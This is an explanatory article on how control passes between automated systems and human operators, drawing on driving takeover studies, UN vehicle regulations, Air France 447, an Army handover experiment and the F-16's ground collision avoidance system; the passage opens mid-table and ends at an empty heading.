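| Assistant, at any stage | Controller takes the aircraft | Label turns white | Controller has the aircraft |

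Going around means breaking off the landing and climbing away. The table does not show whether the controller must agree before the assistant takes an aircraft.

Each combination of state and condition in the table should lead to exactly one result and one signal. Engineers can check this before anyone uses the system. They can also search the logs afterwards for any change of control that had no signal.

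The check soon reveals problems. For example, if the controller confirms at the moment the time runs out, two rows of the table apply and give different results. The designer needs a rule for which one takes priority. Here the fallback probably should, because the pilot may already have started to climb, and a contradictory instruction from the controller could be dangerous.

The conditions also have to be things that the controller can observe or predict, which rules out a noisy estimate of their workload.

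### How early a handback must come

The time budget has to cover everything the person does between the signal and the deadline:

time budget ≥ time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to act

Suppose an aircraft approaches the remote tower's runway at 140 knots (nautical miles per hour), and the assistant detects a vehicle on the runway. If the controller wants the pilot to go around, they must say so before the aircraft is 1 nautical mile out. The controller needs 30 seconds: 5 to notice the signal, 15 to understand the situation, 5 to decide and 5 to give the instruction. In 30 seconds the aircraft covers

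140 × 30 ÷ 3,600 ≈ 1.2 nautical miles

so the handback must begin when the aircraft is at least 2.2 nautical miles out.

That distance depends heavily on the controller's state. Kirwan's *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* says that a sudden, unexpected event usually disrupts a pilot's thinking for about 20 seconds. If an alarm startled the controller in the same way, they would need 50 seconds instead of 30, and the handback would have to begin 2.9 miles out.

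The fallback takes time too. Suppose the assistant waits 10 seconds for the controller to acknowledge the signal and then alerts a supervisor, who also needs 30 seconds. The first signal must now come 40 seconds before the deadline, or about 2.6 miles out. If the fallback is an automatic instruction to go around, the assistant can wait longer for the controller, because the fallback takes only as long as sending the instruction.

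Some problems appear too late for the assistant to hand the aircraft back to the controller. If the vehicle enters the runway when the aircraft is 1.5 miles out, only 13 seconds remain before the deadline. A controller who has not been following the approach would become responsible for the aircraft without enough time to act. The assistant should instead instruct the aircraft to go around and inform the controller, so the table lists a problem with too little time left as a separate condition. An assistant that can't give a safe instruction on its own should therefore not be responsible for an aircraft this close to the runway.

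Where possible, a fallback should create more time, as the Swedish tower assistant DiTA did by sending an aircraft into a holding pattern. This works only while the aircraft is still far enough from the airport.

### How long drivers take

Most measurements of handover time come from cars. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019), a meta-analysis of 129 studies with 4,556 participants, reports an average takeover time of 2.72 seconds. Takeover time here is the time from a request or critical event to the driver's first intervention, by steering, braking or pressing a button. The averages in individual experiments ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

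Much of this variation depends on the conditions. Zhang and colleagues compared experiments that changed one thing at a time:

| Change | Effect on average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Longer time budget | 1.35 seconds slower |
| Driver holding a device, such as a phone | 1.33 seconds slower |
| Second takeover instead of the first | 1.00 second faster |
| Sound added to, or used instead of, a visual signal | 1.41 seconds faster |
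| Driver able to anticipate the request | 0.54 seconds faster |

The evidence for the effects of sound and anticipation comes from only a few studies each. Still, the anticipation result is some evidence that consistent handover conditions save time, because drivers can anticipate a request only if they know what causes it.

Drivers who have more time to take over also take longer to do so. Zhang and colleagues argue that this is often sensible, because drivers check their mirrors and adjust their position before taking over. A fast response can mean the driver had no time to look, so a short average takeover time isn't necessarily a good goal for designers.

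Many of these studies used emergencies, which encourage quick reactions. *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017) measured ordinary handbacks instead. In a simulator, 26 drivers travelled along a motorway at 70 mph while either watching the automated driving or reading a magazine. Every 30 to 45 seconds, a voice and a symbol prompted them to take over or to switch the automation back on. They had instructions to comply only when they felt safe.

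The median driver took about 4.6 seconds to take over after watching the road and 6.1 seconds after reading. The slowest responses took 25.8 and 21.0 seconds respectively. These drivers were under no time pressure, so the slowest times don't show that anyone needed that long. But the drivers had many handbacks in quick succession and expected the next one soon, so someone who has read undisturbed for an hour might take longer.

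Eriksson and Stanton also measured handovers from the driver to the automation, which researchers had largely neglected. Drivers took a median of 4.2 to 4.4 seconds to switch the automation on, but sometimes took more than 23 seconds. Designers may therefore also be wrong to expect people to give up a task at once.

### Why the slowest responses matter most

Average takeover times hide the slow takeovers that cause accidents. Suppose that with one design, every driver takes 5.5 seconds to take over. With another, 95 drivers out of 100 take 4 seconds and the other five take 20 seconds. The second design has the better average, 4.8 seconds. But if the time budget is 10 seconds, the first design never fails and the second fails in five of every hundred handbacks.

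Real takeover times resemble the second design, with most responses close together and a long tail of slow ones. Zhang and colleagues stress that this tail determines the risk of collision, and that rare events such as a driver falling asleep may be among its causes. They found that experiments with slower averages also had more variable times, so an average gives some information about the tail. However, studies usually excluded participants who never responded, so the averages leave out the slowest possible response.

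A more recent review, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, proposes measuring what is left of the time budget after the driver has taken over:

takeover buffer = time budget − takeover time

The buffer should be positive but small. In a 2016 study by Payre and colleagues, described in Eriksson's thesis, drivers who got 2 seconds' warning took 4.3 seconds on average to take over, so the average buffer was −2.3 seconds.

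If the time budget is very long, drivers may mistake the early request for a false alarm and ignore it. Liang and colleagues also cite a finding that 7 seconds was too long at 80 km/h but suitable at 100 to 130 km/h.

In experiments, researchers have often given drivers 7 seconds to take over, but they don't agree that this is enough. The studies that Liang and colleagues tabulate recommend between 5 and 15 seconds. Some of the disagreement comes from different definitions of "enough". One study found that older drivers preferred 45 seconds to 15, while another, which used both efficiency and safety as criteria, found 10 seconds acceptable.

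Liang and colleagues therefore favour time budgets that adapt to the driver and the situation. In one method they describe, the car gives more time to a driver who has been looking away from the road. This makes sense if the car can estimate well how much time the driver needs, but it makes the handover less consistent, because a driver approaching the same roadworks could get 8 seconds one day and 14 the next. A reasonable compromise is a fixed minimum that everyone knows, with extra time when the system can provide it. The signal and the fallback should stay the same whether or not the driver gets extra time.

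The evidence on traffic is less settled. Zhang and colleagues found that drivers took about half a second longer to take control when there was other traffic. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, associates heavier traffic with faster takeovers. Traffic gives drivers more to look at but can also make them hurry, so the result may depend on which effect is stronger in a given experiment.

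It is also unclear how well simulator results apply to real roads. Only five of the 129 studies used a real car. Liang and colleagues compare the studies with 1,143 takeovers that four manufacturers reported. The manufacturers' averages ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. These drivers were faster, but they were testing the cars and expected trouble.

None of these figures apply directly to a control tower, because a driver can see the road as soon as they look up, while a controller may have to reconstruct a sequence of clearances at another airport. The controllers who reviewed CODA wanted five to six minutes' notice of mode changes, far more than any time budget for cars. Response times should be measured in the tower itself, and the time budget should be based on the slowest few per cent.

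### Why hands on the controls are not enough

Researchers also disagree about when a takeover is complete. Liang and colleagues distinguish between the moment when the driver's hands and feet are back on the controls and the driver's first deliberate action. Researchers usually take that action to be turning the wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal by more than 10 per cent.

Liang and colleagues prefer the deliberate action because the time people take to grab the wheel hardly changes between situations. If grabbing the wheel depended on understanding the traffic, it should take longer when the traffic is complicated, so it seems closer to a reflex.

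Even a deliberate action doesn't prove that the driver has understood the situation. A driver frightened by an alarm may brake hard when the right response was to change lane. Zhang and colleagues mention several studies in which drivers with little time responded quickly but dangerously, with severe braking or steering. In terms of the inequality, these drivers acted before they had fully understood the situation.

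In a tower, the assistant could require evidence that the controller understands the situation before it hands back an aircraft. Pilots already repeat important instructions so that the controller can check them. Similarly, a controller who takes an aircraft back could choose the reason for the handback from a short list, or tell the pilot what the problem is. A wrong answer would show that the controller had misunderstood. The designer has to add a few seconds to the time budget for this check, and it would be unsuitable when the controller has to act immediately.

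### Handbacks in the UN's rules for cars

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets requirements for most parts of a handover, which a car must meet to be approved. It covers automated lane keeping systems, which steer, accelerate and brake without further input from the driver. They may operate only on roads that have a barrier between the two directions of traffic and no pedestrians or cyclists. The regulation has been in force since January 2021, and the United Nations treaty record lists 57 parties. It originally limited the systems to 60 km/h, but a version in force since January 2023 allows up to 130 km/h.

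The regulation calls the request to take over a transition demand. Manufacturers must declare which types of situation will cause one. If the driver doesn't respond, the car performs a "minimum risk manoeuvre", which normally ends with the car stationary:

| Time after the transition demand | What the car does |
|---|---|
| Immediately | Keeps driving, and stops showing films or other entertainment on its own displays |
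| After 4 seconds at the latest | Makes the warning stronger |
| After 10 seconds at the earliest | Starts to slow down, with its hazard lights on |
| After stopping | Switches the system off until the driver restarts the engine |

The car should normally brake no harder than 4 metres per second squared during the manoeuvre. It should stop in the safest place it can reach, such as the hard shoulder if it can change lanes.

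For events known in advance, such as the car's motorway exit, the demand must come early enough for the car to stop before reaching them if the driver does nothing. At 130 km/h, a car covers 361 metres in 10 seconds. Braking at 4 metres per second squared then takes another 9 seconds and 163 metres. The demand must therefore come at least 524 metres before the exit, and earlier if the car brakes more gently.

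The car must request a takeover as soon as it detects an unexpected event, such as a load falling from a lorry. If a collision is imminent, it has to brake or swerve itself and may keep control until the danger has passed. The same principle applies to an assistant that sends an aircraft around when there is no time to consult the controller. After a severe failure, the car may start its minimum risk manoeuvre immediately.

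In Eriksson and Stanton's experiment, the slowest drivers took more than twice the regulation's 10 seconds. They might have responded faster to an escalating alarm, but some drivers still won't have taken over when the car starts to slow down. The fallback of stopping the car reduces the risk from a slow driver but doesn't remove it, because a stationary car in a live motorway lane is a hazard.

Under the regulation, when the driver takes hold of the wheel in response to a demand, the system may switch off only if it also confirms that the driver is attentive. It can do this by checking that they are looking at the road or mirrors, or that their head is turned towards the driving task. This is a better test than checking only for hands on the wheel, but a driver can look at the road without recognising the hazard.

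Before any handback, the car must also check that the driver is available. It needs at least two signs within the past 30 seconds, such as blinking and a conscious head movement. If it can't detect them, it warns the driver, and it must demand a takeover if the warning continues for 15 seconds. These checks should detect a driver who has fallen asleep, but someone absorbed in a film could pass them. They also don't ensure that the driver has put down their phone, although Zhang and colleagues found that holding a device is one of the main causes of slow takeovers.

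To prevent a silent transfer, another rule prohibits the car from automatically changing to a different mode that continuously steers or controls its speed when the system switches off. Otherwise, a driver might feel the car steering and think the system was still responsible. The car must also show the driver that the system is off, and record its interactions with the driver so that investigators can establish who was in control.

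The UN has since added supplements to the regulation. OICA and CLEPA, the associations of vehicle manufacturers and suppliers, have proposed another in *UN R157* (2026), which concerns information about national traffic rules and consultation between approval authorities.

### The newer UN rules

In June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). They include UN Regulation 185 and a parallel global technical regulation. According to the vehicle-rules database GlobalAutoRegs (2026), Regulation 185 covers passenger and goods vehicles of all sizes. The regulation will enter into force on the date specified in it for countries that have not objected or opted out, according to a United Nations notice dated 30 July (2026).

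The new rules rely less on fixed tests. According to the meeting records in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), the emphasis is on how manufacturers manage safety, the evidence they present for it and how they monitor vehicles on the road. This suits systems whose behaviour is too varied for a list of tests. But drivers can't learn a safety argument in a manufacturer's files the way they can learn a fixed number such as Regulation 157's 10 seconds.

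By October, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council, a road safety group, already wanted clearer rules on handovers. GlobalAutoRegs lists two requests from them. In one, they say the text doesn't clearly define when a system starts the procedure for switching itself off, and propose that a vehicle should be able to tell the person to get ready without this counting as the start. In the other, they ask for a method of transferring control during the procedure.

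If a manufacturer counts an early notice as the start of a handback, the driver's time to take over may run out before the actual request comes. If another manufacturer doesn't count it, the same message means different things in the two cars. A separate "get ready" signal is a good idea because it lets drivers start noticing and understanding the situation before the deadline matters, but only if they can tell it from the demand to take over.

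### Remote ships

An autonomous ship may have nobody on board to take over, in which case it hands control back to an operator on shore. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* distinguishes remote supervision, in which the operator monitors the ship and intervenes when necessary, from remote control, in which the operator steers it in real time. The review found that unsafe human actions cluster during handovers and emergencies.

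A backup operator supervising a ship follows its navigational information and decides whether to take over, while a passive operator stays on standby until the system explicitly requests help. When a handover begins, the backup operator already understands some of the situation, but the passive operator knows almost nothing about it, like a driver who has been reading. The same alarm should therefore come earlier for a passive operator.

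Ships are slower than cars and aircraft, so operators often have minutes instead of seconds to respond. But a large ship also needs a long distance to turn or stop, so the handover must come early enough to allow for it. Suppose the operator needs five minutes to understand the situation and the ship needs 1 nautical mile to avoid an obstacle. At 15 knots, the ship covers 1.25 nautical miles in those five minutes, so the signal must come at least 2.25 nautical miles before the obstacle.

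If the link to shore fails, the signal may never reach the operator, or the operator's command may never reach the ship. So the ship needs a fallback that works without the link, such as slowing down in open water. The right fallback depends on where the ship is, because stopping in a narrow channel could block other ships. The designer can keep the fallbacks consistent by defining the areas in advance and showing the operator which fallback currently applies.

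The review proposes displays that adapt their explanations to the operator's state, partly so that operators can take over in time. It also recommends practice in realistic simulators. The benefit of practice may be more certain, since drivers in Zhang and colleagues' analysis were 1 second faster on their second takeover than on their first.

### Air France Flight 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 with 228 people on board was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, at 35,000 feet over the Atlantic, when ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The French accident investigation bureau, the BEA, described what followed in its 2012 final report.

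When the computers detected that the speed readings no longer agreed, the autopilot disconnected, followed soon afterwards by the system that controlled engine thrust. The flight controls also switched to a mode without the software that normally prevents the pilot from stalling the aircraft. An aircraft stalls when its wing meets the air at such a steep angle that it loses lift. The new mode also made the aircraft roll more readily. The pilots therefore took over an aircraft that was harder to fly than the one the automation had been flying, at a height where they had little practice of flying by hand.

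The aircraft signalled these changes with an alarm for the autopilot and messages that the autopilot and automatic thrust were off and that protections were lost. Within seconds, the pilot flying said he had the controls. The handover would count as a success if judged only by the signal, the acknowledgement and the confirmation.

But the crew got no message that the computers had rejected the speed readings, which was the reason for everything else. The pilot not flying realised they had lost the speeds, but the crew never carried out the procedure for unreliable airspeed. The pilot flying pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed, slowed and stalled. Valid speeds returned after about a minute, but by then the crew had lost track of what the aircraft was doing.

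Other signals made the situation harder to understand. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither pilot mentioned it. Later, the measured speed became so low that the computers treated it as invalid and the warning stopped, although the aircraft was still stalled. When the pilot lowered the nose, which was the right response, the speed became valid again and the warning came back. Lowering the nose may therefore have seemed to cause the stall. Guidance bars on the displays also disappeared and reappeared, and at times indicated that the pilot should raise the nose.

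The pilots also transferred control silently between themselves. About a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, the pilot who was not flying took priority over the controls, and the pilot flying took it back almost at once without saying so. The captain, who had been resting, returned to the cockpit at about this time and had to understand the situation without an orderly account of what had happened.

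The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the handback, and everyone on board died. The time budget was close to zero, because the autopilot disconnected before the pilots knew that anything was wrong. The aircraft also had no equivalent of the minimum risk manoeuvre. It could not stop as a car can, and it had no automatic mode that could keep it flying without reliable speed readings.

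The design of the handover wasn't the only cause. The BEA also criticised the pilots' handling of the aircraft and their training. Crews in earlier incidents with blocked probes had kept control, so the handback was survivable. That doesn't mean it was well designed, because it relied on pilots to work out for themselves what the computers had already detected. The BEA recommended that the European regulator consider a dedicated warning to help crews understand what the aircraft's monitoring had found.

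## Who should decide when control changes hands, the person or the system?

On Flight 447, the autopilot returned control to the pilots, who could not refuse or delay the handover. Most designs let someone choose when control changes hands, so the designer has to decide who chooses and what happens if they don't.

### From command to forced transfer

The main arrangements differ in who starts the change and in what happens if the operator does nothing:

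| Arrangement | Who starts the change | If the operator does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Command | The operator | Nothing changes |
| Consent | The system proposes it | Nothing changes |
| Veto | The system announces it | The change goes ahead after a set time |
| Forced transfer with override | The system makes it | The change stands, but the operator can reverse it |
| Forced transfer without override | The system makes it | The change stands until the system ends it |

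These arrangements concern the transfer of a whole task, while the ten-level scale mostly describes single actions. For example, an assistant might need the controller's consent to take over routine clearances at one airport, but then send each clearance unless the controller vetoes it.

Operators who command a change of control themselves always know when it is coming. They can also use information that no sensor has, such as a phone call about a delayed flight. But they have to remember to make the change, often when they are busiest. In the Swedish tower experiment, some controllers needed several reminders before they activated DiTA.

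When the system needs consent, it proposes a handover and the person decides whether to accept it. The drawback is that the person has to respond to every proposal. The overload detector described earlier fired about every seven minutes, and two out of three firings were wrong. A controller would therefore have to respond to many unnecessary proposals, and the useful ones would come when the controller was overloaded.

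A veto helps an operator who is too busy to answer, but it gives them real control only if the veto period is the right length:

time the person needs to decide ≤ veto period ≤ time before waiting does harm

Suppose a controller needs 25 seconds to notice a message, understand it and decide. If the assistant is going to take over routine clearances before a rush that is five minutes away, a one-minute veto period works well. But if a vehicle enters the runway 13 seconds before the controller would have to act, no veto period can work. A ten-second one would end before the controller could decide, so it would amount to a forced transfer.

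Forced transfer requires no decision from the operator and works even if they are unconscious or looking the other way. But they may not notice the change, and the system may be wrong. Vogl and colleagues cite earlier studies in which forced transfers reduced awareness, slowed responses and damaged trust. They also cite Casner and Schooler's argument that such transfers can be a vital safety net when a person is slow to respond or incapacitated.

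### Inagaki's argument for machine authority

Aviation designers have traditionally held that the pilot should always have the final say. The Japanese engineer Toshiyuki Inagaki argued that this can't be right in every situation. One of his examples is an engine failure during take-off. Above a speed called V1, an aircraft can no longer stop safely on the runway and has to take off even with a failed engine. The pilot has time to decide if an engine fails well below V1, but if it fails just below, the aircraft may pass V1 while the pilot is still deciding, and braking then could send it off the end of the runway.

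Inagaki analysed this choice with a probability model and concluded that neither the pilot nor the computer should always have the authority. The pilot should decide when there is time, but the computer should be able to act without permission when there isn't. He and his colleagues proposed a level between 6 and 7 on the ten-level scale, at which the computer tells the person what it is about to do and then does it without waiting for an answer. This avoids the delay of a veto period and makes the action less surprising.

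A simplified calculation, which is not Inagaki's own model, shows when his argument works. Suppose an alarm suggests that the machine should take over. Let p be the chance that the takeover is really needed and r the chance that the person responds in time. M is the harm if a necessary takeover doesn't happen, and F is the harm from a needless one. If people who respond in time always decide correctly, and the machine always succeeds when it takes over, the expected harm per alarm is:

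- p × (1 − r) × M if the machine asks for consent
- (1 − p) × F if the machine takes over at once

The overload detector, for example, is right 32 per cent of the time. If the controller answers in time in 80 per cent of cases, and a missed takeover does twice as much harm as a needless one, the assistant should ask the controller before taking over. Counting a needless takeover as one unit of harm, the expected harm is 0.32 × 0.2 × 2 ≈ 0.13 units if the assistant asks and 0.68 if it takes over at once.

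Suppose that, with the vehicle on the runway and 13 seconds left, the controller has a 10 per cent chance of responding in time. Suppose also that only 5 per cent of such alarms are real, but a collision is a thousand times worse than a needless go-around. If a needless go-around counts as one unit of harm, the expected harm is 0.05 × 0.9 × 1,000 = 45 units from asking the controller and 0.95 units from sending the aircraft around at once. The assistant should therefore act without asking, even though most of these alarms are false.

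The estimate of F is the weak point. Boeing underestimated F for MCAS, which also acted without the pilots' approval, because the company assumed that pilots would respond to a malfunction within three seconds. Designers can also make forced transfer look more necessary than it is by building systems that detect problems late. If a better sensor spots the vehicle a minute earlier, the controller has time to decide.

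The argument also affects who is responsible. If people should be responsible only for what they have the authority and ability to control, a pilot can't be responsible for a decision the machine made in the last second before V1. The people who gave the machine that authority are responsible for it.

### The US Army experiment

In an experiment published in November 2025, Vogl and colleagues at the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory directly compared consent with forced transfer. They also tested transparency, meaning how much the system shows of its state, reasons and intentions.

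Twenty-four Army aviators, averaging about 2,590 flight hours, took part. Each did four tasks at once on a desktop simulator: switching off warning lights, retuning radios after spoken instructions, keeping a drifting circle on a target, and pumping fuel to keep two tanks at the right level. They had to score at least 60 per cent on every task in training before they could start.

Each aviator then completed four ten-minute sessions, one for each combination of display and handover. When a model's estimate of workload rose above an upper limit, the system chose the task whose automation should reduce workload most. In the voluntary sessions, the switch for that task turned red to suggest automating it. When the estimate fell below a lower limit, a switch turned green to suggest taking a task back. The aviators could follow or ignore these suggestions. In the forced sessions, the system made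 the changes itself, and the aviators could neither start nor reverse them.

With the opaque display, aviators saw only the switches. The transparent display added a panel showing the current workload estimate and the two limits. It also let aviators partly adjust how the system made its decisions, so the two displays differed in the control they gave as well as the information they showed.

The automation's target score was 80 per cent on three of the tasks and 85 per cent on tracking, similar to or slightly better than a novice's. These scores measure task performance, not how often the automation's decisions were right.

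The researchers measured workload with ratings, task scores, heart activity and pupil size. To measure situation awareness, they froze the simulator, blanked the screen and asked questions about the situation. They measured trust with a questionnaire and by recording how much aviators looked at tasks the automation was doing. Vogl and colleagues interpret the overall results as follows, where η² is roughly the share of variation that a factor accounts for:

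| Outcome | Effect of display | Effect of handover | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workload | Higher with transparent display (p = 0.002, η² = 0.35) | No clear effect (p = 0.205, η² = 0.07) | Significant (p = 0.006, η² = 0.29) |
| Situation awareness | Better with opaque display (p = 0.005, η² = 0.29) | Better with voluntary handover (p < 0.001, η² = 0.58) | Significant (p = 0.012, η² = 0.24) |
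| Trust | No clear effect (p = 0.098, η² = 0.11) | Higher with voluntary handover (p = 0.002, η² = 0.34) | Not significant (p = 0.131, η² = 0.10) |

The researchers conclude that the opaque display with voluntary handover was the best combination, and the transparent display with forced handover the worst. They therefore advise designers to hide the system's workings by default in demanding flight, and to show them on request, in training or in quieter phases. They also recommend that the system normally get the crew's consent before a handover and force a transfer only in emergencies such as an imminent collision, with a clear justification and a quick way for the crew to take back control.

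### Do the results support the advice?

The averages for the four conditions support the advice on handovers better than the advice on displays. The table below gives task scores in their original direction, so higher is better:

| Measure | Opaque, forced | Opaque, voluntary | Transparent, forced | Transparent, voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multitasking efficiency | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
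| Warning lights score | 63.8 | 66.6 | 67.6 | 67.3 |
| Radio score | 47.7 | 61.7 | 40.8 | 76.7 |
| Fuel score | 77.5 | 82.7 | 77.7 | 79.1 |
| Workload questionnaire (0–100, lower is better) | 61.1 | 61.8 | 62.2 | 59.9 |
| Perception of the situation (0–1) | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Comprehension (0–1) | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Projection, or anticipating what comes next (0–1) | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
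| Trust in the system's performance (1–7) | 3.87 | 4.14 | 4.03 | 4.24 |

Vogl and colleagues say that transparency made multitasking less efficient, but their figures show the opposite. They reversed the task scores for the analysis so that a higher number would always mean more workload, which turned good scores into large negative numbers, such as −0.83 for multitasking efficiency. They then seem to have read the reversed scores as if they were the originals. They don't explain how they calculated multitasking efficiency, but they say they reversed it because higher original values meant better performance. The warning lights score, which is easier to interpret, was also better with the transparent display.

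After correction for multiple comparisons, the displays differed significantly on only these two workload measures. The aviators' own workload ratings hardly differed between displays.

The overall workload result doesn't show which display was more demanding. The researchers condensed ten measures into seven components, each a weighted mix of the measures. The degrees of freedom they report (1 and 23) suggest they then tested a single combined score. Because it is arbitrary whether a high value on a component means more workload or less, a higher combined score doesn't necessarily mean more workload.

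The same problem affects projection. Average projection was about 0.29 with the opaque display and 0.63 with the transparent one (p < 0.001), but Vogl and colleagues say the opaque display improved it. Their more detailed analysis is consistent with these averages. It gave each condition a score in which better projection counted negatively, so the opaque display's higher score means worse projection. Vogl and colleagues took it as a sign of better projection.

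Comprehension was better with the opaque display (about 0.78 against 0.70), so the evidence on awareness is mixed, although the larger difference favours transparency. But for one projection question, participants had to say how many seconds remained until the next workload rating, which is quite different from anticipating a real flight situation.

Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues found in *Adaptable Automation Transparency* that people used automation more accurately when it was more transparent. Letting operators choose the level of transparency worked no better than a fixed setting. These findings add to the case against hiding the system's workings until operators ask to see them.

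The evidence for voluntary handover is stronger. Radio scores averaged about 69 with voluntary handover and 44 with forced. This may be because aviators who could choose gave the automation the task they found hardest. Comprehension was also much better, at about 0.84 against 0.64. But one comprehension question was about which tasks the automation had recently done. People remember their own actions better than a machine's, so the question favours anyone who operated the switches themselves.

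Aviators scored higher on some awareness measures when handover was forced. Their perception scores averaged 0.64 with forced handover and 0.56 with voluntary handover, a significant difference. They also looked back at the tracking task more often in the forced sessions. Vogl and colleagues count looking back more often as a sign of awareness but attribute it to voluntary handover.

The trust result depends mostly on gaze. While the automation was doing the fuel task, aviators spent an average of about 26 per cent of their looking time on that task with forced handover and 13 per cent with voluntary handover (p = 0.049). No other individual measure, including questionnaire scores, differed significantly between the two kinds of handover.

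Vogl and colleagues interpret less looking at the fuel task as better calibrated trust. It could equally be complacency, since the automation was far from perfect. Aviators in the forced sessions also had a good reason to watch the fuel task, because the system could return it to them at any moment. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. To show calibration, it would have had to vary the automation's reliability and test whether trust changed with it.

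The forced condition was also extreme. *The United States Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory Multi-Attribute Task Battery* (Vogl, McCurry and colleagues, 2024) defines forced automation in this simulator as a takeover that the operator cannot reverse until the system allows it. The experiment therefore can't show whether aviators disliked having the system start the transfer or being unable to stop it. A forced transfer with an override might have done much better.

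Finally, the experiment used simplified tasks that people without pilot training can learn, and nobody's life depended on them. Vogl and colleagues acknowledge this, along with the small sample and the short time for trust to develop. The results support asking for consent before routine transfers, at least compared with a system the operator can't overrule, but they don't support hiding how the system works.

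### Does choice lead to good choices?

*The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025), a related study from the same laboratory, suggests that giving people the choice isn't enough. The study tested 17 Army aviators in four trials of about five minutes each, with the same kinds of task. The aviators could switch on automation whenever they liked (command), and the system also prompted them to do so when their performance fell below a threshold (consent). No transfer happened without the aviator's agreement.

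The automation was 70 per cent reliable in half the trials and 90 per cent reliable in the other half. The aviators were free to choose whether to use it, but they used it about equally at both levels of reliability, perhaps because five minutes was too short to learn how reliable it was. Their answers to trust questionnaires didn't predict how much they used it.

The type of task mattered more. Aviators switched on automation themselves in 59 of 68 trials for the fuel task and 51 for tracking, but only 25 for the radio and 24 for the warning lights. Fuel and tracking need continuous attention, so automating them frees more attention for other tasks.

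Prompts differed in that aviators were more likely to follow them when their workload was high, whatever the task. They may have accepted help when they needed it, or they may have been too busy to consider whether the help was good. The second explanation would be a problem in a control tower, because controllers would consent automatically in heavy traffic.

Prolonged use of automation was more strongly associated with aviators starting it themselves than with starting it after a prompt. Ranes and colleagues see this as evidence that the operator's control is important. Another possible explanation is that aviators started automation themselves for tasks they already meant to leave to it. Performance scores were about one point higher for every extra 10 per cent of the time that aviators used automation, but perceived workload was not lower with more use.

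### A forced takeover that pilots accept

The F-16 fighter's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes control without asking the pilot, yet it has won pilots over. It stops the aircraft from flying into the ground. Fighter pilots can lose consciousness in tight turns, or concentrate so hard on a target that they don't notice they are descending. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, such crashes account for 75 per cent of F-16 deaths, and the system can prevent 98 per cent of them. Requiring consent would be useless here, because an unconscious pilot can't give it.

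The system compares the aircraft's path with the terrain and acts when a collision is imminent. According to *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (Hobbs and Li, 2023), it waits until a human pilot would already have pulled up. It then rolls the wings level and pulls the nose up at 5g, five times the force of gravity. Pilots can understand and predict this simple manoeuvre.

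The system avoids needless interventions mainly by waiting until the last moment. F-16 pilots often fly low on purpose, so a system that reacted to every steep descent would interrupt them constantly. A pilot who is conscious and aware of the ground will normally pull up before the system has to, so if they haven't by the last moment, something is probably wrong. In terms of the earlier calculation, waiting makes p much higher. It also leaves less room for error, so the recovery has to work the first time.

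The system's designers ranked their requirements in the order "do no harm, do not interfere, prevent collisions". Preventing collisions is the system's main purpose but ranks last, so the designers would rather miss some collisions than endanger or obstruct a pilot who is flying safely. The system also checks its hardware and software before it acts. Hobbs and Li add that such systems need adjustable settings, because an intervention that is a nuisance on one mission may be welcome on another.

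The pilot can override Auto GCAS, according to Defence Blog. That makes it a forced transfer with override, unlike the forced condition in the Army experiment. Pilots can stop it if they think it is wrong, but it doesn't need them to do anything if they are unconscious.

The takeover is also brief. In a case described by Fighter Sweep, less than 30 seconds passed between the loss of control and full recovery. The system acted at 8,760 feet and 652 knots, or about 1,100 feet per second. At that speed, a vertical dive from that height would last about eight seconds.

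After an automatic recovery, the pilot can take over an aircraft that is no longer in danger. Asia Times describes a 2016 case in which an Arizona Air National Guard pilot passed out and the F-16 dived towards the ground before the system pulled it out of the dive and levelled it. The pilot came round and took the controls without realising what had happened. This pilot had time for a few seconds of confusion, whereas the pilots of Flight 447 received an aircraft that needed an immediate and correct response.

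Pilots' acceptance of the system depended on it making few mistakes. In one study of pilots' trust that Hobbs and Li cite, a pilot said that a single error would probably lead pilots to turn the system off. Testing was therefore extensive and, according to Air Combat Command, included 103 flights and 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure. Even so, 1,670 successes in a row are statistically compatible with a failure rate of up to about one in 560. A Fighter Sweep writer interviewed several current and former F-16 pilots and had yet to meet one who disliked the system. This evidence is informal, but it fits the system's continued use.

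The US Air Force's ground collision avoidance system has saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since its introduction in 2014, according to the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli division. NEWSru.co.il reported the figures on 2 December in *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). This is the latest count, but Hobbs and Li gave the same figures in 2023, so it may be out of date. Israel is about to install the system on its own F-16s. The US Navy also plans to fit it to its Super Hornet and Growler aircraft, according to Aviation Week.

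The number of aircraft saved doesn't measure the problems caused by needless interventions. But it is unusually direct evidence of benefit, because an aircraft diving at the ground with an unconscious pilot would almost certainly have crashed otherwise.

Auto GCAS is a poor model for an assistant that takes over tasks when it infers that the operator is overloaded. Pilots almost always want to avoid hitting the ground, so Auto GCAS hardly needs to infer what they want. The assistant has to infer both whether the operator needs help and whether they want it. Its takeovers may also last for minutes and happen several times an hour, whereas most pilots will rarely, if ever, need Auto GCAS.

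MCAS is a cautionary example. Like Auto GCAS, it automatically moved the aircraft's nose in response to a supposed danger, but it relied on one sensor, activated repeatedly and was unknown to the pilots. The two systems show that whether a takeover is acceptable depends on more than whether the pilot consents first.

### Which arrangement suits which situation

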